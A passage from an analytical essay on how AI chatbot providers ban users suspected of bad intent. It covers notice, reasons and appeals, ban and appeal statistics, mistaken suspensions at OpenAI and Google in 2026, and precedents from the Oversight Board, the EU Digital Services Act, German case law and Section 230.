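| Similar users of one provider | Rates of mistaken flags and bans by language, region and type of customer, plus a list of the prohibitions relaxed for governments |
| One provider over time | How current reviewers would decide old cases, alongside the dates on which rules and classifiers changed |
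| Different providers | How each company would decide the same set of invented cases |

Individual complaints are poor evidence of unequal treatment, because even a large disparity is hard to detect from a few cases. Suppose a provider wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages in standard English and 2% in another dialect. A researcher would need about 2,300 harmless messages in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

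An outsider could run that test with harmless messages. Running it with prohibited requests would be riskier, because Anthropic forbids creating multiple accounts to send similar inputs that violate its policy. A researcher who used matched accounts this way without the company's permission could lose all of them.

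## Notice, reasons and appeals

A provider that has misjudged a user's purpose often finds out only if the user tells it, because the innocent explanation may not appear in the conversation. For example, in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a cybersecurity recruiter called tanwe described pasting candidates' CVs into ChatGPT to screen them. The CVs contained phrases such as "exploit development" because the candidates had done that work for clients, and OpenAI closed the account for "Cyber Abuse".

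tanwe appealed, and OpenAI upheld the ban in a standard message that ruled out further appeals. After the forum post, a representative moved the case to a private support ticket, so the outcome isn't public. Nor is OpenAI's side of the story. If tanwe's account is accurate, though, a reviewer who read the CVs could have settled the matter in minutes.

### Six parts of a fair process

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the US Supreme Court held that the procedure a person is due depends on what they stand to lose, how likely a mistake is, how far extra safeguards would help, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government. The ruling doesn't bind AI companies, but the same reasoning suggests that a warning needs little procedure and the loss of a firm's account needs much more. A dispute over a chatbot subscription doesn't require witnesses. A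 banned user mostly needs notice, reasons, a chance to answer, a new reviewer, a deadline and a remedy.

Notice means telling users what has happened to their account. It is most useful before a ban, when they can still correct the problem or save their work. A provider can reasonably skip the advance warning if it suspects a user of planning an attack, but that suspicion rarely justifies not telling the user afterwards.

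A statement of reasons identifies the rule and the conduct that broke it. A notice that gives only a category, such as "Cyber Abuse", leaves the user to guess which of perhaps hundreds of messages caused the ban. Providers have a valid reason to withhold details, which would also teach malicious users what to avoid. But they could often give the rule and the date of the conversation without revealing how they detected the violation.

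A chance to respond matters most when the dispute is about intent, because the user holds much of the evidence. In *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse*, rfrisch reported having 12 years of experience in security testing and receiving two warnings from OpenAI. OpenAI lifted the first after rfrisch explained the work, but upheld the second, issued on 14 June. The two warnings may have concerned different conduct, but rfrisch didn't know what had triggered the second and so couldn't address it directly.

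A fresh reviewer is someone who didn't make the first decision and has the power to reverse it. Sending an appeal back to the same classifier doesn't meet this standard.

Deadlines matter because a correct decision can come too late. In *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 described a security researcher whose account OpenAI had closed for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). OpenAI restored the account after 11 days, apologised, and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. If that is right, OpenAI had misread its own rule, and the researcher's purpose should never have been in question.

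The remedy for a mistaken penalty should restore the user's access, data and paid time. It should also remove the violation from the account's record, because it could make the next penalty harsher.

### What the companies promise

Consumers banned by Anthropic can log in to their closed account and fill out an appeal form. The company's help page lists only general grounds for bans, such as repeated violations of the usage policy, and doesn't promise to tell users which rule they broke. The Safeguards team, which also designs the detection systems, handles appeals. If Anthropic puts an organisation on hold for unusual activity, a member can click a button to request a review. Users can contest a warning by email.

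The equivalent page from OpenAI also gives only general grounds. Users appeal through a link in the ban email or, if they can't open it, through a web form. OpenAI asks them for "any relevant context or details regarding your usage". That is a fair question, but hard to answer for someone who doesn't know which usage OpenAI objected to. One user, whose organisation lost access on 9 July, wrote in *Account Deactivated* (2026) that OpenAI's email alleged activity its policies didn't permit, without any clear explanation. Users can appeal warnings the same way, according to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*

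Google has made a broader commitment. Its general terms of May 2024 promised to give users advance notice where reasonably possible, describe the reason and let them clarify, except in cases such as a risk of harm or an ongoing investigation. In November 2026 Google added that it normally warns people who misuse Gemini and disables only that service, as Sharma (2026) reported in *A Google account ban just went viral*.

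| Element | Anthropic (consumers) | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | May end access without any | Normally an email; an earlier warning for some violations | A warning first for misuse of Gemini |
| Reasons | General grounds on a help page | General grounds on a help page | Promised in the 2024 terms, with exceptions |
| Chance to answer | Form, after the ban | Link or form, after the ban | Promised before action in the 2024 terms, with exceptions; appeal afterwards |
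| Fresh reviewer | No promise | No promise | No promise in the 2024 terms |
| Deadline | "as soon as we can" | "as promptly as possible" | None in the 2024 terms |
| Remedy | Access restored, but no liability for losses | Access restored; subscriptions and credits repaired after its error in June | Access restored; wider use of text-message checks so that users can recover accounts themselves |

xAI's position is harder to establish. Under SpaceXSI's terms, the company may close an account without notice, and it is unclear whether banned Grok users can expect reasons, an independent review or a decision by any particular date.

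The most important gap is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to have appeals reviewed by someone who wasn't involved in the original decision. They may well do this in practice, but users can't hold them to it. Anthropic's business customers at least have the 30-day notice period described above. EU law requires some online services to give reasons and allow appeals, but it covers only part of what chatbots do.

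### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic has published totals for its bans, appeals and successful appeals every six months since the second half of 2024. The percentages below are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturn rate | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturned bans as a share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 0.14% |
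| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 3.6% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 3.5% | 0.37% |

The overturn rate is the share of appeals that end with the decision reversed. The percentages are approximate because they are rounded and because some people appeal in January against a ban from December.

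Between late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's bans and the appeals against them both grew roughly eightfold, while overturned bans grew almost 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. A larger share of the bans may have been mistaken, or reviewers may have become better at recognising mistakes. A single faulty detector could also have produced a large batch of bans that reviewers then reversed.

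In early 2026, 99.6% of Anthropic's bans stood, almost all because nobody successfully challenged them. That rate doesn't show that the bans were correct, because people have many reasons not to appeal. A casual user may switch to ChatGPT, and someone who runs a network of fake accounts can replace the lost ones.

Automated accounts could greatly distort the figures. Suppose software had created 10.4 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts and nobody appealed those bans. All 398,000 appeals would then have come from the owners of the other million accounts. The appeal rate for those accounts would have been about 40%, compared with 3.5% for all banned accounts, and 4.2% of them would have been restored.

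The failure of nearly 90% of appeals doesn't show that the bans were accurate either. A reviewer who rejected every appeal unread would have an overturn rate of zero. Let *q* be the share of appellants who are innocent, *s* the share of innocent appellants whom reviewers restore, and *f* the share of guilty appellants whom they restore by mistake. The overturn rate is

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*

Anthropic's published figures are consistent with either about 4,000 or about 86,000 innocent appellants remaining banned, depending on how often reviewers restore innocent users. Both estimates assume that reviewers mistakenly restore 2% of guilty appellants. If they also restore 90% of innocent ones, the latest overturn rate implies that about 10% of appellants were innocent, which gives the lower estimate. If they restore only 30% of innocent ones, about 31% of appellants were innocent, which gives the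 higher estimate.

The bans also have very different grounds. In its report for early 2025, Anthropic described enforcement only for violations of its usage policy. In its report for late 2025, it also included violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Anthropic may have been counting the same kinds of bans throughout, but the change makes the figures harder to compare. Regional bans don't depend on intent, so even a perfect measure of accuracy across all bans could hide a poor record in the few cases where intent matters.

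The figures support a rough minimum for wrongful bans. If every ban Anthropic reversed on appeal in the first half of 2026 was a mistake, it wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts, or about 230 a day. If unappealed bans were wrong at the same rate that Anthropic reversed appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably far too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than the operators of automated accounts.

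Anthropic could estimate the error rate of its bans much better by having new reviewers decide a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed, without knowing the original outcome. With 1,000 cases, it could estimate an error rate of around 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. A separate sample of bans that depended on intent would be even more informative, though the reviewers would also make mistakes.

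### What other companies disclose

OpenAI, Google and xAI don't appear to publish a comparable worldwide series. OpenAI does publish data on complaints in the EU, in standard templates that accompany its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The letter covers ChatGPT, its search feature, the catalogue of custom GPTs, the first version of the video generator Sora and the developer forum.

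In its EU data, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions is higher than the number of people who lost access. It also counts each action separately, so one piece of content can lead to both a removal and a closed account in the totals. OpenAI cautions against comparing services. Anthropic also files an EU report, which covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law. Neither company's EU data can be compared directly with Anthropic's worldwide totals.

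The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at several American universities, scores AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. It used to cover reasons and appeals more fully. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of about 41 points, down from 58 the year before. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

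These scores measure disclosure on topics from training data to water use, so xAI's 14 points don't show how it treats banned users. The 2025 edition also dropped the indicators on justifying enforcement decisions and on appeals. Wan and colleagues replaced them with indicators on how often companies enforce their policies and how the rules vary by region, and kept one on enforcement methods. A company can now earn full marks for its usage policy without disclosing whether it gives banned users a reason or an appeal.

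The change matters because companies have responded to the index before. While preparing their reports for the 2024 edition, several clarified how they enforced their usage policies. The new indicator on enforcement statistics should encourage more companies to publish totals like Anthropic's, but these totals don't show whether a banned user could understand or contest the decision.

### OpenAI's error in June 2026

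On the afternoon of 5 June 2026, some people found they could no longer use ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI later acknowledged on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended".

Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's status log for the incident. OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and had identified the problem by 14:20. It declared the incident resolved at 16:09, but was working on it again by 19:09 and found more affected users at 21:19. It closed the incident the next morning, 16 hours and 50 minutes after the incident began. By then it had restored the accounts it considered wrongly suspended and emailed their owners, and it had been repairing lost subscriptions and credits. The log doesn't give the cause or the number of accounts affected.

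OpenAI probably didn't judge these users' intent. The company identified the problem within an hour and reversed it in bulk, so it looks more like a technical failure than a series of misjudgements, though a faulty abuse detector could have been responsible.

The appeals process worked less well for users who weren't part of the bulk repair. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, wrote that they appealed immediately and were rejected before OpenAI announced a fix. Madbaron says people who had waited got their accounts back, but support staff said that they were "unable to override or manually re-review" a final decision.

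An OpenAI representative gave a different version on the forum, saying that the company had banned Madbaron a day before the larger event and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. However, the representative dated the event to July instead of June. Madbaron thought the ban had come on a Thursday, and 4 June was a Thursday, so the representative may well have been right that the ban was separate from the event.

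Other users had even less information. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, Kanon0917, a computer science student, reported being banned at 17:53 UTC on 5 June, after OpenAI had first declared the problem resolved but before it found the additional users. A representative moved the case to a private ticket. In *OpenAI False Ban on June 7, Appeal Denied on June 9*, Zeppeli lost access two days after the error and reported that neither the rejection nor support staff identified the rule at issue. OpenAI later escalated that case to a specialised team.

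rvarella, in *Account Deactivated*, lost access on 5 June itself and received what looked like an automated rejection. A representative recommended appealing again, but rvarella replied that the system wouldn't allow it. The representative then confirmed that the outcome stood, declined to give any further information about the decision, and suggested requesting a copy of the data through OpenAI's privacy portal.

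Some of these users may have broken a rule, and people who deserved their bans can write convincing posts. But a provider that discovers a mass error should reopen every appeal it decided while the error was active, including those it called final. Otherwise, users who appealed quickly may do worse than those who waited.

### The ChatGPT deactivations of November 2026

From 7 November 2026, users again reported losing their ChatGPT accounts, many without receiving an email. Some were subscribers who paid $200 a month. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described the reports as unverified. Unlike in June, OpenAI didn't call the suspensions a mistake.

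OpenAI's support account told banned users to appeal through the link in their ban email or the official form, and said it couldn't discuss individual accounts in public. The reply did not explain why OpenAI had closed their accounts, according to 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), a Chinese business news report from 9 November.

Users and journalists proposed their own explanations for the bans. 机器之心 noted that around 2 November OpenAI had begun limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. OpenAI's new usage policies, due to take effect on 20 November, would also require approval for intermediaries that sell access to its models. Many of the reported bans affected people who shared accounts, resold access or bought subscriptions in countries with lower prices. Other banned users said that only they had used their accounts. OpenAI had not confirmed any of these explanations,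 and the bans may not all have had the same cause.

OpenAI seems to have rejected some appeals very quickly. VPNLab's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026) collected several users' reports from forums. One user, who said they had no other accounts, reported that OpenAI closed theirs over an alleged link to a banned account and rejected their appeal about an hour later. Another, a subscriber for around four years, said OpenAI rejected their first appeal within minutes and a second, more detailed one in about a minute.

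If the timing is accurate, software almost certainly made that decision, because nobody can read a detailed appeal and check it against an account's history in a minute. An automated answer is defensible for some simple facts, such as whether a payment card appears on 50 accounts. It is much less defensible for a disputed link to someone else, because the link may come from a shared network or a second-hand device, which the user could explain to a human reviewer.

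It is not known whether OpenAI judged anyone's intent in these cases. Most of the suspected grounds don't require such a judgement, since sharing an account or reselling access breaks the rules whatever the purpose. Suspected distillation, which means training another model on ChatGPT's answers, could involve a closer judgement, because a researcher and a competitor may send similar requests. According to VPNLab, one of the banned users belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity specialists and protected the account with a physical security key. That makes it more likely that the account belonged to a real professional, but doesn't rule out a breach. Without reasons from OpenAI, neither the users nor anyone else could tell which grounds applied.

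### The Google account ban of late November

On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account. He said that Antigravity, Google's coding app, had required an identity check before he could use its models, and that Google banned him while he was trying to complete it. Millions of people saw the post. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email, photos and everything else attached to a Google account by using Gemini.

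Google restored the account within a day. In a statement on 30 November, it called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said AI use had nothing to do with it, Sharma reported. An automated system that looks for hijacked accounts had produced a false positive.

By its own account, Google therefore hadn't judged Noah's intent toward its AI tools. Its system was checking for signs that someone else had taken over the account. That is a question of identity, which is easier to resolve than one of intent. Google said it would greatly expand text-message verification so that more people could recover their accounts themselves. A code sent to a phone is decent evidence that its owner is present, but it couldn't have shown OpenAI why tanwe was pasting in CVs about exploits.

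The commitment to disable only the misused service also matters more at Google than it would elsewhere. A Claude ban mainly takes away Claude, but losing a Google account can also lock someone out of other companies' services, because password-reset links go to their Gmail address. Another developer, Ed Andersen, hadn't lost his whole Google account, but he complained that same weekend that a freeze on his payments account had spread to his advertising income and YouTube earnings. Google's promise about Gemini wouldn't have helped him, since his trouble began with a food payment.

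Noah also had help from Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, who replied publicly to another developer who had shared the post, promising that the company would fix the problem. Sharma pointed out that most people in the same position have only the appeal form. rvarella had made the same complaint about OpenAI in June, after explaining that they didn't have "thousands of followers to make noise".

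## Precedents from social media moderation

Social networks were closing accounts with little explanation long before chatbots existed, and outside reviewers, regulators and courts have ruled on how they do it. Some rulings concern what a user meant, while others concern what a company owes a user it wants to punish, regardless of intent. Nearly all of them are about published posts, so some fit private conversations with a model poorly.

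### The Goebbels quotation

In October 2020, a Facebook user posted a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. The quotation recommended appealing to emotions over intellect and treated truth as unimportant. The user added no comment but meant to compare Donald Trump's presidency with fascism, and friends who replied seem to have understood this. Facebook removed the post for supporting a dangerous individual, although its "memory" feature had prompted the user to reshare it two years after first posting it.

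The case went to the Oversight Board, which Meta, Facebook's owner, set up and funds to review its decisions. According to the Board's *Nazi quote* (2021), Facebook treated any quotation from a person on its list of dangerous individuals as support for that person, unless the user made a different intent explicit. Moderators looked only at the post, not at the friends' comments. Facebook had published neither the list nor the rule about quotations, and it didn't tell the user which standard the post had broken.

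The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post, and the company did so immediately, according to Meta's *Case on a Nazi quote*. The Board applied a test from international human rights law, under which a restriction on speech must rest on clear and public rules, serve a legitimate aim, and go no further than necessary. Facebook failed the clarity requirement, partly because its policy didn't explain how it worked out a user's intent. The Board accepted that a company moderating at this scale may have to remove some posts that lack context, but it found this removal unnecessary because the words of the quotation, the friends' replies, the user's location and the approaching election all suggested an innocent meaning.

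The part of the decision about publishing rules applies easily to AI. If a provider presumes that certain requests are malicious unless the user explains them, users need to know that before they write a prompt.

The presumption itself doesn't transfer well to chatbots, because an explanation changes what readers see on Facebook but doesn't change what a chatbot's answer can be used for. A caption such as "this is how our president argues" stops a post from praising Goebbels, even if the person who wrote it secretly admires him. But a list of poisons is just as useful to a murderer who claims to be writing a novel. An AI provider therefore can't give a stated purpose as much weight as Facebook could. It also can't infer much from the lack of one, since most people ask a chatbot questions without saying why.

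### A ban based on threats

The Oversight Board mostly reviews decisions about individual posts. In June 2026, it decided its first case on a permanent account ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta had closed the account.

The Board considered whether the threats were serious. It had held in earlier cases that people sometimes threaten violence figuratively when they talk about politics, and that companies should allow this. It found no sign that these threats were figurative. One image contained no intelligible message apart from the threat, and the political comment in the other had nothing to do with the journalist. She told the Board that the man had a history of violence and had stalked her offline. Meta had already restricted the account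 ten times without changing his behaviour, and the Board upheld the ban.

The Board was much less satisfied with how Meta makes such decisions. Meta can close an account after a single "egregious" violation, and its reviewers consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board called these factors extremely broad and warned that two reviewers could reach different outcomes on the same information. It also warned that reviewers who follow detailed instructions too mechanically can miss a real threat. It wanted a more detailed framework that still leaves room for context, and a penalty between a temporary ban on live broadcasts and the permanent loss of an Instagram account.

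The Board then set out principles for the whole industry. It said companies should publish the thresholds for each penalty, tell banned users which rule they broke and what part automation played, let them explain themselves in writing, and have a human review the appeal in borderline cases. These principles are not binding, and the Board still can't take appeals from people who lose their accounts. It received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission, largely from users who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reported that Meta welcomed the decision and said it would review the recommendations.

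The criticism of open-ended factors applies at least as strongly to AI providers. Anthropic's usage policy gives no criteria for choosing between a warning and a ban. Providers would find it harder to establish intent the way the Board did, because the Board had a published threat, an identified victim and the victim's own account of what the man had done offline. A provider looking at a question about toxins usually has none of these.

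Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, much as an executive learned of Google's mistaken ban in November 2026 through a viral post. No AI provider appears to have given an outside body like the Board the power to reverse its bans.

### Numbers, notice and appeal

The Santa Clara Principles, published in 2018 by a group of civil society organisations and academics, call for companies to publish figures on removed posts and suspended accounts, tell each affected user which rule they broke, and offer an appeal to someone who took no part in the original decision. A 2021 revision added broader principles, including that reviewers should understand the language and culture of the posts they judge. Facebook, Google, Reddit and others endorsed the original version, but a company faces no penalty for ignoring it.

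These requests make as much sense for a chatbot as for a social network. Anthropic already publishes totals for bans and appeals. The principles also call for a breakdown by rule, which would separate bans for using Claude in an unsupported country from bans that depended on a judgment of intent.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU turned many of the same ideas into law in 2022 with the Digital Services Act (DSA). The law covers illegal content and also platforms' enforcement of their own terms, which accounted for 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, according to European Commission figures in Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. Four of the DSA's articles matter most to someone who has lost an account.

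**Article 14** requires a service's terms to explain in clear language what restrictions it may impose on users' content and how it uses algorithms and human reviewers to enforce them. The service must apply those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights. A permanent ban based only on suspicion would be hard to reconcile with this wording.

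**Article 17** requires a service to give a statement of reasons when it restricts a user because of content the user provided. The statement must identify the restriction, the facts behind it, the legal or contractual rule, any use of automation, and the ways to contest the decision. The recruiter who lost a ChatGPT account after pasting in candidates' CVs reported receiving only the label "Cyber Abuse". Under Article 17, OpenAI would have had to state the facts it relied on, and the recruiter could have responded to them.

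**Article 20** gives users at least six months to complain to the company, free of charge. The company must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and decisions cannot be made by software alone. If reports that some ChatGPT appeals were rejected within a minute are accurate, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it met this standard.

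Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays most or all of the cost. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision is not binding, but both sides must engage with the body in good faith.

These articles protect businesses as well as consumers, unlike the EU's rules on unfair terms. A company like Belo, which lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once, could rely on them if it were in the EU and the articles applied to the service.

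### How often users win

Users who complain to the platform itself succeed fairly often. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested during the law's first two years. Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed in early 2026. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the EU figure includes removed posts and reduced visibility as well as lost accounts.

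Appeals to the independent bodies appear to succeed more often, but the rate depends heavily on what counts as a win. Appeals Centre Europe, the largest body to publish recent figures, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
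| Platform overruled after the body reviewed the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform upheld after the body reviewed the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| User won by default because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of the time when default decisions are counted, and 59% of the time when the Appeals Centre could review the content. The 59% figure covers both appeals to restore a user's own content and appeals to remove someone else's. For removed content alone, users won 52% of the time.

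Appeals helped banned users the least. More than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts fell within the Appeals Centre's scope, but it received enough material to decide fewer than 150 of them, and it ruled against the platform in 35% of those. That figure may understate how often platforms are wrong about suspensions, since a company has more reason to hand over evidence when it expects to win, but there are too few cases to be confident of the true rate.

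Another body, the Berlin-based User Rights, judged the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases in 2025. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues compare this figure with the Appeals Centre's 59%. They also found that a favourable ruling often changed nothing. Complainants at User Rights got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, but in fewer than 7% of those against Meta's platforms. Two of the five researchers work for User Rights and the other three for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in seeing the system grow, although the low figure for Meta reflects poorly on that system.

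The evidence these bodies ask for would be a further obstacle in a dispute over intent. The Appeals Centre requests the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. That is enough for a dispute over a single post, but a finding that someone runs a click farm may depend on weeks of conversations that each look harmless. Some platforms already argue that Article 21 doesn't cover bans for repeatedly sharing content, though the Appeals Centre says this is incorrect.

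### How far the Act covers chatbots

The DSA places different duties on different kinds of service. Article 14 applies to all "intermediary services", a broad category that includes search engines. Article 17 applies only to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. Articles 20 and 21, on appeals, apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. A private conversation with Claude doesn't reach the public, so Articles 20 and 21 very probably don't cover it.

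Anthropic considers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai to be covered by the DSA. The overview to its report for 2025 doesn't list them, but it describes blocking web addresses in search results, so web search is evidently one of them. Anthropic treats the protections it trains into its models as relevant to aspects the DSA doesn't cover.

OpenAI's DSA report also covers ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, which suggests a broader, or at least more cautious, view of the law. OpenAI says users may challenge "certain" decisions under Article 20 but doesn't identify them. Its general page about enforcement, *Transparency & content moderation*, says the company "may notify" users of its reasons, though it must do so where Article 17 applies.

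On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reported that the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies because searching the web is one of the ways it can respond to queries. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

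From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service poses to society, reduce them, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that most people use ChatGPT through the chat interface, which doesn't necessarily search the web. They think it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

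Even after the designation, someone who loses a ChatGPT account over a private conversation probably can't take the case to an independent body, because Articles 20 and 21 protect users of platforms and the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. The Commission designated Reddit as a very large online platform on the same day, so a user who loses a Reddit account over a post does have that option.

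The position for the main features of a chatbot is roughly as follows, though no court has confirmed it:

| Feature | Article 14: fair rules | Article 17: reasons | Articles 20 and 21: appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private chat | Applies if the chat counts as an intermediary service | Unsettled | Very unlikely to apply |
| Web search | Applies | Unsettled | Don't apply |
| Public catalogue of custom chatbots | Applies | Very likely applies | Probably apply |

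Article 17 could be the most useful of these to banned users. The DSA treats cloud storage as hosting even when nobody else can open the files, and OpenAI and Anthropic similarly keep users' files and past conversations for them to return to. The companies could argue that storage is only incidental to a service that generates new text. Even if users won that argument, Article 17 covers only penalties for content they provided. A company might still not have to give reasons to someone banned for living in an unsupported country or because their account was linked to another.

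The independent bodies aren't ready for such cases either. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine of them. None names AI chatbots among its areas of expertise, though one that works only in Hungarian accepts all types of dispute.

### A German right to be heard first

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already gone further than the DSA in one respect. On 29 July 2021 it decided two cases, III ZR 179/20 and III ZR 192/20, about users who had posted hostile remarks about migrants. Facebook had deleted the posts as hate speech and temporarily blocked the accounts.

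The court applied the German law on unfair standard terms, reading it in light of the constitution. It weighed users' freedom of expression against Facebook's freedom to run its business, and concluded that Facebook could ban speech that criminal law allows, and could delete posts and block accounts to enforce that ban. But Facebook's terms did not commit it to the fair procedure that the court required.

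The required procedure depends on the penalty. Facebook may delete a post first, as long as it promptly tells the user. Before it blocks an account, it must tell the user what it plans to do and why, let the user reply, and then decide again. The court allowed companies to skip the advance hearing only in narrow exceptions, which their terms must define. Article 17 of the DSA requires reasons only once the penalty takes effect.

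The court held that Facebook's terms were void because they lacked these commitments. *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective* (Etteldorf, 2021) explains that users were therefore entitled to have their posts and accounts restored. They did not have to show that they had followed Facebook's rules, so a company with a defective procedure could lose its contractual power to punish even people who clearly deserved it.

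Anthropic and OpenAI would have some difficulty meeting this standard. The advance warning in OpenAI's European terms is for exporting data, and the appeal comes after the ban. Anthropic's 30 days' notice doesn't apply when the company alleges a material breach, which is when a user most needs to reply. German consumers can probably rely on German law against either company. According to the headnote of the German Federal Court's *Hassredevorwurf* (2021), German law would have applied to Facebook's users even if the terms had not chosen it, because these were consumer contracts.

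The companies could argue that Facebook was a special case. The court gave weight to Facebook's dominant position, its importance for taking part in social life, and the difficulty of moving to another network. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Deplatforming auf Grund von Nutzungsregeln der Anbieter von Social Media-Plattformen* (2022), a study by the German parliament's research service, lists these points in its summary of the judgment. A banned Claude user can open a Gemini account the same day without losing an audience. A private prompt also contributes less to public debate than a post does.

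These are good reasons to give the user's freedom of expression less weight, but they weaken the case for a hearing much less. Facebook's moderators could read the posts about migrants, and a reply from the users would probably have told them little. But when a provider suspects a security tester of breaking into a network, the client may have authorized the test in a signed letter that the provider hasn't seen. A hearing before the ban is the easiest way to find out.

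Providers might still avoid the ruling by ending the contract on ordinary notice without alleging a breach. The Nuremberg appeal court, whose judgment was one of those under review, had suggested that Facebook could do this because the contract had no fixed length, though perhaps only for an objectively justified reason. Notice would protect a German user from sudden loss but not from a provider's mistaken judgment. The ruling does not require an independent reviewer, and the parliamentary study questioned whether it is enough for a company to reconsider its own decision.

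### Section 230 and a blocked competitor

The US Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly because it feared that online services would stop removing offensive material if doing so exposed them to lawsuits. Section 230(c)(2) therefore protects these services when they restrict access to material.

Under part (A) of the provision, a service isn't liable for restricting, in good faith, material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Under part (B), a company isn't liable for giving others the technical means, such as filters and antivirus programs, to restrict such material. Part (B) doesn't mention good faith. Both parts largely let the company decide what is objectionable.

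*Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019) tested how far that goes. Both companies sold anti-malware software. In 2016, Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs" and began to flag and block Enigma's products. Enigma sued for false advertising and interference with its business, alleging that Malwarebytes's real aim was to hurt a competitor. Malwarebytes answered that it found Enigma's programs objectionable and that Section 230 left that decision to it. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case.

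The federal appeals court for the western states reversed that decision two to one. It held that "otherwise objectionable" doesn't cover material that a company blocks to suppress competition. The majority reasoned that Congress had wanted to help people control what they saw online, and that a company that blocks its rivals' products for its own benefit does the reverse. The dissenting judge thought the statute's text contained no such exception.

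Enigma had won only the right to continue its lawsuit, because losing immunity doesn't make a company liable. The trial court dismissed the case again on other grounds. In 2023 the appeals court revived part of it, holding that calling a program "malicious" or a "threat" can be a statement of fact that a court can test.

*Enigma* allows a court to examine the company's intent rather than the user's. This could matter for AI providers because they have an obvious commercial interest in some bans. They forbid customers to use a model's output to build a competing model, and a start-up that tests Claude thoroughly may look much like one that is copying it. If Anthropic cited a cybersecurity rule to get rid of such a customer, *Enigma* would be a strong precedent against immunity. But Anthropic would usually have no need for a pretext, because it could rely on its rule about competing models.

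Whether Section 230(c)(2) covers AI bans is also doubtful. It protects a service that restricts access to "material". A Facebook ban stops other people from seeing the banned user's posts, while an OpenAI ban stops the user from using a tool. OpenAI could argue that the answers ChatGPT would have given are also material. If a court accepted that argument, part (A) would protect OpenAI when it sincerely but carelessly concluded that a user had bad intent, which is the mistake most banned users complain about.

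Social networks have more often relied on a neighbouring provision, Section 230(c)(1), which prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of other people's content. This provision is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the company's own model writes the answers. It also does not protect a company from every claim that it broke a promise. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the same appeals court allowed users to pursue claims that Meta had broken a commitment in its terms to act against fraudulent advertisements. An AI company that promised users notice and reasons, and then gave neither, might therefore have no immunity. However, the companies' American terms contain few such promises, so users could rarely rely on this argument.

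### Private conversations and future acts

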